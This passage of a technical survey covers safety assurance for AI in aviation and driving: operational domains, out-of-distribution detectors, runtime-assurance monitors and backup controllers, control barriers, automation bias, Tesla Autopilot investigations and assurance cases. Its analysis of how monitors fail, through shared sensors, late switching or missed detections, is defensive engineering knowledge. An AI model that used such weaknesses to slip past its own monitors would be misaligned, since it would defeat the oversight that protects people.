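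This is better than judging coverage by eye, as Stefani and colleagues say an earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace did. But a 60% reduction of ten billion boxes would still leave four billion. Larger domains would need a much greater reduction, presumably through grouping, which the VerticalCAS study did not use because it had so few parameters. Grouping can hide a dangerous distinction. If snow and rain share a parameter, a test in heavy rain might fill the box for heavy snow.

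The method also doesn't yet handle categories that have no natural order. It can handle time of day because developers can convert it to a light level. Runway markings and the kind of terrain around an airport could both affect the runway detector, but they would need separate treatment.

Full coverage is also weak evidence about failure rates. One test covers a box, but a network that failed half the time in those conditions could easily pass it. Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. An applicant still needs many tests drawn from the expected pattern of use. The coverage check helps prevent the applicant from leaving out a rare and dangerous combination of conditions because ordinary flights seldom produce it.

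### Deriving the domain from data

Experts may not know how the parameters interact, particularly when weather is involved. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) construct the domain from conditions that developers have already recorded, reversing the usual order.

Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. The method then gives every other condition a score for its closeness to that anchor. If dᵢ is the distance from anchor i, measured in units that the method sets separately for each anchor and parameter, the score is

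αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2)

This equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The scores combine into a total:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ··· (1 − αₙ)

A condition belongs to the domain if its α is at least a threshold ζ. For example, a condition that is one unit from one anchor and two units from another has scores of about 0.61 and 0.14, so its α is about 0.66. If ζ is 0.5, this condition is inside the domain. A condition three units from both anchors has an α of about 0.02 and is outside it.

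Developers first decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then set ζ using recorded conditions that they did not use in the construction. They can also supply examples known to be outside the domain. If one of these scores too high, the method repeatedly shrinks the reach of the anchor that contributes most to the score. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends.

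The resulting shape can follow the data closely, whereas a simpler method would draw the smallest convex shape around all the points. If every recorded approach was either in bright sun with long visibility or under cloud with short visibility, the convex shape would also include unrecorded combinations in between. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on a real aviation application, and proved that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the calculated domain converges to the volume of the true domain.

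For the runway detector, this approach has the advantage of excluding conditions that the data don't cover. If no aircraft collected images at low sun angles, those angles will fall outside the domain. But the method doesn't account for how well the network performs. A condition in which the network often fails can lie well inside the domain unless developers mark the failures as outside examples. The method also works only with recorded parameters. If nobody recorded whether a solar farm was in view, the method can't show that it matters.

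### Noticing that the aircraft has left the domain

A limit is useful in flight only if a person or system can detect when the aircraft crosses it. Torens and Gupta (2025), also at DLR, call for mandatory supervision of the environment during operation, including a check that conditions match the training data. Some parameters are simple to check. The aircraft can calculate the sun's angle from its position and the time, and software can measure the brightness of an image.

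EASA distinguishes two kinds of input that an operating domain should exclude. An outlier has at least one listed parameter out of range, such as a sun angle of 5° when the minimum is 10°. A novelty is within every listed range, but would have been outside the domain if the developers had included a parameter they overlooked. A solar farm that confused the network would be a novelty, and checking the listed ranges would not catch it.

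Developers can add a detector that compares the whole image with the training data. EASA's concept paper describes one as a function that should give a high probability to data from the expected distribution and a low probability to other data. But such a detector also makes mistakes. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 is outside the domain, and that the detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 approaches, it will catch 95 of the 100 outside the domain, miss 5, and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in ten will be genuine, so pilots may soon learn to ignore the detector.

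If the detector is itself a neural network, the applicant must also show where that network works. Christensen and colleagues excluded such detectors from their method because each would need its own ODD. Their distance formula is easier to inspect, but it uses only a list of measured parameters, so it can't detect novelties that those parameters don't capture.

A warning also needs a response. The runway detector can simply blank its display, because the pilots have other ways to find the runway, but a function that steers the aircraft needs a monitor that hands control to a backup.

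### Whether a language-model assistant can have a domain

The 2024 concept paper leaves large language models to later issues. EASA (2026) has since opened a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers functions that operate without a human present.

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed a way to extend the ODD to general-purpose models. An assessor would describe each use under five headings, shown here with examples for the crew assistant.

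| Category | What it covers | Crew assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and task | Questions about procedures for one type of aircraft |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role, including those who label data or oversee the output | Two pilots, one of whom checks each answer in the manual |
| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise or spread, such as data, sensors, software and the interface | An outdated manual, or a tablet that cuts off the end of an answer |
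| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language and similar attributes | Pilots who ask questions in a second language |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect, such as data, equipment and money | The airline's flight records |

The assessor looks for hazards by considering the categories in combination. For instance, an outdated manual is more dangerous if the second pilot checks the answer in the same manual. The assessor repeats this for each use, because the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in different fields.

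This is a good way to find hazards, but it does not set limits the way the runway table does. "Questions about procedures" has no numerical range, so nobody can divide it into boxes or measure how close a question is to the edge. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the probability of each hazard. The categories therefore describe a use well enough for people to discuss it, but they do not give the developers a test set or the aircraft an automatic check.

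Free text is hard to specify with ranges, partly because it has no intermediate values like those of a physical parameter. If the runway detector works with the sun at 30° and 32°, it will probably work at 31°. But "Can I land with the anti-skid system on?" and "Can I land with the anti-skid system off?" differ by one word and may need opposite answers, so a correct answer to one is little evidence about the other.

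The important properties of a question also have to be interpreted. An instrument can measure visibility, but it takes judgement to tell whether "Are we going to be all right with this wind?" is about procedures, landing performance or a nervous passenger. Software can make that judgement, but if it is another language model, it needs its own operating domain, just as a learned detector does for images.

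A single message can also combine several subjects, and its meaning may depend on an earlier message. For example, "What if it's wet?" is a request for a stopping distance only if the previous question was about a runway. A complete list of permitted questions would therefore have to include the conversations in which pilots might ask them.

One solution is the fixed question format that might also make a proof feasible. If a pilot chose from 50 runways, 10 weight ranges, 10 wind ranges and 6 surface conditions, there would be 30,000 combinations, and developers could test them all. But conventional software can already calculate a landing distance from those entries. The language model is most useful when pilots can ask whatever they like, and coverage is hardest to show in that case.

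At present, a crew assistant can have an OD but hardly an ODD in EASA's sense. The airline can specify the aircraft type, the users, the approved manuals and the phases of flight. Several of these limits are measurable, and software could switch the assistant off below 10,000 feet. But developers do not yet have a description of the questions that is precise enough to measure coverage and detect when a question falls outside it. If they find one, the airline could treat the assistant more like the runway detector. Until then, the airline has to make the system safe even when the model receives a question outside the intended range, for instance by restricting what the model can output.

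### Tesla Autopilot and limits that nobody enforces

Even a measurable limit does little if people can still use the product outside it. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road. Tesla stated in its manuals that the steering function, Autosteer, was meant for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings or pedestrians, but for years drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

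After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, recommended that manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. In 2020 the NTSB concluded that, without such limits, it was foreseeable that drivers would keep using Tesla's Autopilot outside its intended conditions.

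The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation in 2021. By June 2022 it had detailed information on 106 crashes. In about half of these, the driver had not responded adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor was use of the system in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as roads other than controlled-access highways, or rain, snow and ice.

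NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489 for reasons such as too little information or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet | 145 |
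| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

These figures are good evidence that drivers used Autopilot in conditions the manual warned about and often failed to supervise it as the manual required. They do not show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent, because they do not account for the distance driven.

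In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, almost all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, the roads it was meant for, but the update did not prevent that use. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

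On the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had received reports of crashes in cars with the update, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In October 2024 the agency began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It examined, among other things, whether the system could detect that its cameras no longer had a clear view. This is the same problem as detecting that the runway detector has left its domain. NHTSA upgraded that investigation in March 2026. Tesla had stopped including Autosteer as standard on new US cars that January.

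Safety engineers use the term foreseeable misuse for behaviour that the designer did not intend but could easily have predicted. Tesla's position that the driver is responsible has some merit, because the driver had agreed to supervise the car and an attentive driver could have prevented or reduced the harm in the 211 frontal crashes. But a designer can predict that people will pay less attention after hundreds of uneventful trips. The car's navigation system could usually identify the type of road, so Tesla had a practical way to enforce at least one of its limits. Relying on a written warning is easier to justify when no such means exists.

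Misuse may well be rarer in a cockpit than on the road, because airline pilots receive training on each system, work in pairs, and can face discipline from their airline for ignoring a procedure. But they face similar pressure to use a convenient tool beyond its limits. Software can enforce some limits, such as allowing the crew assistant only above 10,000 feet, by reading the altitude. A rule that allows only questions about procedures is harder to enforce, because the software has to decide what each question is about, and a pilot can word a request for a stopping distance as a question about the landing procedure.

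## Restricting what the AI may do: monitors, backup controllers and human approval

An airline that cannot control which questions reach the crew assistant can still limit what happens when an answer is wrong. Engineers do the same with AI that steers a vehicle or runs a factory. Either a simpler device can overrule the AI, or a person has to approve each action. The safety argument then depends mostly on the device or the person and needs few claims about the AI.

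### Two ways to add AI to an existing controller

Winther and Fredriksen start from a plant that conventional control logic already runs, and describe two ways to add AI to it.

In one design, engineers add an AI and a monitor to a plant that already has conventional control logic and an independent safety function, such as a reactor trip system. In each control cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the old logic to run the next cycle. If the process still drifts towards danger, the safety function shuts the plant down, so the monitor is needed only to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. For safety, the engineers only have to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, so the AI could even keep learning in service.

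The other design has no independent safety function. The old control logic used to keep the plant safe, and now it runs only when the monitor returns control to it. The engineers must then support three claims:

1. The monitor detects when the system is outside its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
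3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old control logic to fail in this task.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer the independent safety function but consider the monitor-and-backup design viable in many situations. Its viability depends mainly on how fast the system can change. A large tank of water warms up over many minutes, which leaves plenty of time to switch to the backup, while an aircraft a few metres above the runway may leave less than a second.

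The claim about the old control logic is harder to support than it looks, because the logic's operational profile has changed and its old failure rate no longer applies. It may have run for twenty years without an accident, but it was in control the whole time and may seldom have let the plant come near a limit. As a backup, it takes over only near the limits, in states that the AI has brought about.

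### Runtime assurance and when to switch

The monitor-and-backup design is a form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and switches to a trusted backup before the system crosses a limit. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verified one.

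The standards body ASTM International has turned the idea into a practice for aircraft, F3269. According to Winther and Fredriksen, developers can assure a function during operation instead of at design time if it is too complex to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite a 2017 version for unmanned aircraft.

The monitor has to switch early enough. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor and brakes need 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car then slows down at 5 m/s². It travels

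20 × 0.5 = 10 m

before the brakes act, and another

20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m

while braking. The backup must therefore take over at least 50 metres before the obstacle. At 40 m/s the distance is 180 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking, it is 90 metres at the original speed. None of these figures includes a margin for errors in the measured speed or distance.

The monitor also has to detect the obstacle from that far away. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for cars that deals with this, called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if it is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

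With illustrative values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the guarantee covers an obstacle 0.6 metres tall from 50 metres away, which is just enough at 20 m/s. It covers an obstacle 0.35 metres tall only from 25 metres. If obstacles that small matter, the car in the example has to stay below about 13.5 m/s, or 49 km/h. The simple detector's range therefore limits the car's speed, however good the AI's perception is.

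### Control barriers

An abrupt switch at the last moment is uncomfortable and can be dangerous in itself. Control barrier functions provide a more gradual rule. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The controller must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. This means that the system may approach the limit quickly while it is far away but must slow its approach as it gets closer. At the limit itself, h is zero and may not decrease at all.

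For example, let h be an aircraft's height above a floor that it must not cross, and let α be 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. If the controller always obeys the condition, h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which is always above zero.

However, the aircraft must be physically able to comply. It can't level off instantly from a fast descent, so h has to include speed as well as height. For the car, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/10, where v is the speed. At 20 m/s, h is zero when the car is 50 metres from the obstacle.

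Finding a suitable h is difficult for a machine as complicated as an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a different method that a computer can run in flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began immediately. The current state counts as safe if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and end in a condition that it can maintain. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's:

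command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

λ is close to 0 far from the limits, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the limits, where the backup has full control.

The team tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system prevented both. The system completed all 14 test points over five flights. In a test of acceleration limits, the aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands slightly late. Engineers would have to set such limits with a margin.

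Fourteen successes alone show only that the failure rate is probably below one in five, so most of the support comes from the mathematical proof. The proof models the aircraft as a single point flying without wind. It places few restrictions on the pilot's commands, so it should also apply to an AI pilot, but the tests don't confirm this because a human pilot flew all of them.

### Multiplying failure rates

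Suppose that an AI controller leaves its bounds once in 100 hours, and that the monitor and backup together fail to recover once in 100,000 such demands. If the failures are independent, the hazard rate is

10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

or one in ten million. This just meets the limit for a hazardous failure condition, but it is 100 times too high for a catastrophic one.

Engineers could realistically collect evidence for both figures. By the rule of three, 300 hours without an excursion would support the AI's figure, and 300,000 recoveries without a failure would support the backup's. Testing the whole system directly to the same level would take 30 million hours. The AI's quality still matters, because if it left its bounds only once in 10,000 hours, the system would meet the target for catastrophic failures with the same backup.

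The result changes completely if the AI and the monitor depend on the same sensor. If the sensor sticks, the AI may leave its bounds because of the false reading, and the monitor, which receives the same reading, will not detect it. Let c be the share of excursions in which one fault defeats both. The hazard rate is then

10⁻² × (c + (1 − c) × 10⁻⁵)

| Share of excursions with a common cause (c) | Hazard rate per hour |
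|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The hazard rate in the last row is about 1,000 times that in the first. A better backup would hardly reduce it, because in nearly all the remaining accidents the monitor never triggers the backup. Shared software has the same effect. *GURU* describes software faults shared by identical copies as the dominant common-cause concern with digital control in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs.

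Using different designs helps, but it is hard to say by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby call it "naive" to multiply two failure probabilities of one in 10,000 and claim one in 100 million. Some cases are hard for all the designs, as happens with separately written versions of a program. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged the person for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any training set would have included such an event. They also point out that no feasible test can establish that two perception systems fail independently, for the same reason that none can establish an extremely low failure rate.

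### Storing a network's known mistakes

Developers don't need a monitor if they can find every mistake a network makes and store the correct answer for each. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center test this approach, called a safety net, on two simplified collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

In aircraft collision avoidance systems, a table calculated in advance gives the correct advice for each possible encounter between two aircraft. The table for ACAS X, the planned next-generation system, would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables. They ran each network on every entry and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the software would check this smaller table first and use the network only if the encounter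 was not there.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks get about 7,500 entries wrong in the horizontal system and about 810,000 in the vertical one. With a table of corrections, each system gives the right advice for every entry. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a larger table.

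The guarantee covers only the listed encounters. Real aircraft are usually at positions between the listed ones, and the software rounds to the nearest. The horizontal tables contain 41 values for each angle, so neighbouring values are about nine degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. An earlier study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a reduced version of the problem. The full ACAS X tables would also be much larger, about 10,000 times the size for one of the two systems.

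A function can have a safety net only if its possible inputs are few enough to check every one and somebody already knows the right answer for each. Collision avoidance qualifies once engineers have reduced an encounter to a few numbers. The runway detector does not qualify because its input is a picture made of 786,432 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible pictures has about 1.9 million digits, and nobody has a table of where the runway is in each.

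The crew assistant could have a safety net if pilots chose from the 30,000 fixed combinations described earlier, but a table that short fits easily in memory, so the airline wouldn't need the network. A safety net is useful only when engineers already have all the answers and lack only the space to store them. Most of the tasks for which people want a general-purpose model don't meet that condition.

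### When the monitor itself needs AI

Many monitors can be simple because checking an action is often easier than choosing it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. AI can fly the aircraft in any way, because an ordinary navigation system can detect when it reaches the boundary and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

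A self-driving car is harder to monitor. A conventional program can check whether a planned path crosses a pedestrian's path, but AI usually has to detect the pedestrian first. If the AI misses the pedestrian, the program doesn't check for a collision with them and approves the path.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that detecting an obstacle may not be enough to avoid hitting it. The car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that used the same predictions would probably not have predicted the collision.

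Manufacturers can add a simple detector to a car that brakes for obstacles ahead. But forward collisions make up only some of the 37 categories of US accidents in an analysis cited by Bloomfield and Rushby. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

Bansal and colleagues propose giving the monitor limited access to the AI's output, which safety standards normally prohibit. Lane detection, for example, doesn't depend on the AI's obstacle detector, so they argue that the monitor can use it without weakening the guarantee against missed obstacles. The guarantee doesn't cover lane detection errors, which can already mislead the car's planning software. Lane and obstacle detection may also use the same sensors, so glare could affect both.

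A network's own estimate of its confidence is not a good substitute for an independent check. *GURU* notes that these estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which is when a check is most needed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses vision-based landing as its application, finds that research on monitors is split between communities that each cover only part of the risk.

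Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on rails or a dedicated track instead of sharing a road, so it would not need sophisticated AI perception. For the runway detector, conventional software could calculate the runway's expected position from satellite navigation and an airport database, and blank the display if the network's answer is too far from that position. This would catch a taxiway wrongly detected as a runway, but it would not help when satellite navigation fails, which is one of the times pilots would most want the detector.

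### When there is no safe state to return to

Monitor-and-backup designs also need a safe backup. The only backup in Perception Simplex is to bring the car to a full stop, which is usually safe in a car park but not always on a motorway. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) reports that, in US federal crash data, missed objects account for about 10% of self-driving cars' crashes and false detections for about twice as many. In a typical false-detection crash, the car brakes hard for something that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind. A monitor that stops the car too readily could cause the same kind of crash.

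An aircraft has even fewer options. The turn that protected the F-16 requires empty airspace on one side, so it would be useless in a narrow valley. An airliner on approach can usually climb away and try again, but this becomes harder if it is short of fuel or has lost an engine. The engineers must show that a safe manoeuvre exists in every state in which the monitor might intervene. Where they can't show this, they have to keep the AI out of those states, for example by switching to the backup before the aircraft enters the valley.

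### Good actions that the monitor rejects

A monitor rejects anything outside its rules, even if the AI has found a better solution than the engineers thought of. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that if the monitor approves each output, the AI can be only as smart as the monitor. For example, a car's AI might correctly identify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plan to drive over it, but a simple backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard.

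One way to lessen this drawback is to monitor the state of the system instead of each output. The AI may then do anything until the system approaches a limit. This gives it the most freedom, but the backup then always takes over at the last possible moment.

Another option is to let the AI propose a second action. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer reports which limit the first action would violate and requests a new one. If a verified check accepts the new action, the car carries it out. Otherwise the backup takes over. Provided there is time for a second attempt, the car is as safe as before, because every action still has to pass the check.

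Nuclear plants use an intermediate layer called a limitation system, which steps in first to keep the plant within a safe range. The shutdown system acts only if that fails. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, with a second AI system between the main one and the simple backup. This system might also fail to identify the cardboard box, but it could change lanes before the backup has to brake. They rely on it little for safety, which still depends on the simple backup. Its purpose is to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to accept.

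### What a pilot's approval adds

A person who must approve each action is another monitor, so Winther and Fredriksen's three claims apply to that person too. A pilot, for example, must notice a wrong answer in time and be able to manage without the assistant, and the assistant's advice must not make the pilot worse at either. Experiments cast particular doubt on the last claim. They show that people tend to follow automated recommendations without question and to overlook problems when no alarm sounds, which psychologists call automation bias.

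In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability was constant, the volunteers noticed about 33% of its failures. When its reliability varied, they noticed about 82%. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures. The volunteers could spot the failures, but they stopped paying attention when the system seemed dependable and they had other work.

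Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a similar result in 1999. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events on their instruments, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to announce those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

Experts are less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but they still accept too many for their approval to be a reliable safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that were presented as coming from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

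The participants were not airline pilots, who train together and check each other's work. The results may also be too optimistic, because the experimenters introduced far more errors than a good assistant would make, and people who rarely encounter errors have less reason to look for them.

A reviewer who misses half the wrong answers reduces the error rate by only half. In the earlier example, the crew assistant's error rate for stopping distances was 1,000 times the limit for a hazardous failure, so to meet that limit pilots could miss at most one wrong answer in 1,000. No group in these experiments came close to that when it had other work to do.

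Approval is a real check only if the pilot has information that did not come from the assistant. Reading the assistant's answer and finding it plausible checks very little. A pilot who works out the stopping distance from the approved tables before looking at the answer will notice if the two differ, but this takes time and removes much of the reason for asking the assistant.

Human supervisors may also have little time to act when an error matters most. Cummings describes how the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone in 2023 after a Russian jet flew close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. People were supervising the drone remotely, but delays prevented them from intervening.

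An airline could measure how well its crews check the AI's answers by planting wrong ones in simulator sessions. By the rule of three, crews would have to catch all of about 3,000 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than one in 1,000. The result might still overstate how well they check in service, because crews may be more alert in a simulator than on the fourth flight of the day.

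### Which roles to allow

Cummings would exclude generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, from every safety-critical role until researchers can predict when it will make things up. The paper is mainly about weapons, but it describes the technology as currently "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Cummings also calls for physical test ranges and a new science of testing and certification. Cummings does not consider human supervision an adequate remedy, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and start to follow the system blindly.

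Much of the evidence is out of date. Cummings cites a success rate of about 12% for GPT-4 on planning tasks and a 58% rate of invented content in legal analysis, and current models are far better. The argument about prediction is less dated. If an applicant can't say which questions the crew assistant will get wrong, the crew can't use a lower average error rate to judge when to be careful.

But a complete ban seems too broad. Cummings defines a safety-critical system as one that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death, which would include a plant with an independent shutdown system. If the shutdown system really is independent, the owner doesn't need to predict the AI's mistakes. A panel of aviation experts, reported in Aerospace America's *Myths Busted AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe Concludes Aviation Experts*, took nearly the opposite position from Cummings. They said misleading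 information is an old problem, whether or not it comes from AI, and that engineers should deal with it at the system level through requirements and assurance. This approach works only where engineers can build the necessary protection.

In advice from the University of York, *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) takes a position between these and sorts uses by risk. Making illustrations needs little oversight. Summarising medical investigations needs a wider system around the model to prevent or detect likely failures, or reduce their effects. Building that system may take as much effort as developing custom software. Using the model for direct control, such as turning spoken instructions into a car's movements, "could be extremely dangerous" and should wait for laboratory research, industry standards and specialised methods of safety analysis.

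Alexander also advises caution about using generative AI in safety engineering itself. A list of hazards is valuable mainly because engineers learn about the system while writing the list. If a model writes it, the engineers may have a convincing document but little understanding of the system, and nobody can tell from the document alone.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, quote Cummings's warning but then describe how a generative model could work under separate controls. They point out that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable limits. With an external checker, the model only makes proposals, and a separate set of rules determines which take effect.

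For the crew assistant, the possible roles differ in what can catch a mistake.

| Role | What the model produces | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a page | A page number, which ordinary software uses to display the approved page | The pilots, if they notice that it is the wrong page |
| Answering freely | Text in the model's own words | The pilots, if they check another source |
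| Proposing a route | A list of waypoints | Ordinary software that checks fuel, terrain and airspace, then the pilots |
| Flying the aircraft | Commands to the autopilot | A monitor and backup, if there is time and a safe manoeuvre |

The assistant's authority increases down the table, but the risk doesn't necessarily increase with it. Although a proposed route affects the flight more than an answer to a question, conventional software can check most of what makes a route dangerous. It can't check a free-text answer about an unusual warning light, so an airline might reasonably let the assistant propose routes before letting it answer such questions.

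The model's most restricted role is finding a page for the pilots. They see only approved text, so the model cannot show them an invented procedure. It can still choose the procedure for a different fault. If the titles are similar and the crew is busy, the pilots may follow every step of the wrong procedure.

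## Assurance cases: arguing that a specified use is safe

An airline that restricts the crew assistant to finding pages still has to convince the regulator that a wrong page will rarely lead to harm. Its evidence might include a description of the operating domain, test results, an analysis of the display software and records of simulator sessions. An assurance case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety alone.

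Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, quote a British defence standard that ties every safety case to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". An applicant therefore can't write a safety case without first naming the application. The regulator sets goals, and the operator argues that its own methods meet them. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Some regulators now require a safety case by law.

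Assurance cases suit AI partly because the older method, following a list of prescribed measures, works poorly for it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, examine industrial standards that rank safety functions by level and use tables to select measures for each level. The target for the strictest level is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Classification networks typically err between once in ten and once in 1,000 attempts, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The standards also don't state how much any measure reduces software failures. In an assurance case, the applicant must explain why the chosen measures are enough.

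### The parts of a case and two ways to draw it

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The context specifies what the claim refers to, such as the type of aircraft and the operating domain. Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning by which the evidence, or smaller claims, support the larger claim. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without proof. Counter-evidence gives a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater.

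Engineers usually draw the case as a tree with the main claim at the top. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are "goals", a "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, and each branch ends in a "solution", which refers to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes, and a symbol marks any goal that still lacks support.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer kinds of element than GSN and makes each step of reasoning more prominent. The writer adds a side warrant, which states why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. An engineer could express the same case in either notation, but the conditions under which a claim holds are easier to see in GSN, and unjustified steps are easier to find in CAE.

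### A fragment for the runway detector

The top claim for the runway detector might read as follows:

*The runway detector is acceptably safe as an aid for checking alignment on approach, when two pilots use it alongside their other instruments, in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 km, at airports with paved runways and standard markings.*

Suppose the applicant classes a misleading runway position as a major failure, which is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The applicant also assumes one approach per flight hour. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

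| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The engineers have identified how the display could mislead a crew and classified the effects correctly | Failure analysis, reviewed by airline pilots |
| 2. Within its domain, the network marks a wrong position on at most one approach in 1,000 | Tests on whole approaches to runways absent from the training data |
| 3. The monitor blanks the display for all but one in 200 of those wrong positions, and whenever conditions leave the domain | Tests with low sun, a dirty lens and deliberately wrong positions |
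| 4. Pilots can continue safely or abandon the approach when the display goes blank | Simulator sessions |

A misleading position reaches the crew only if the network errs and the monitor misses the error. The rate is then

10⁻³ × 1/200 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per approach

or one in 200,000, which is within the limit.

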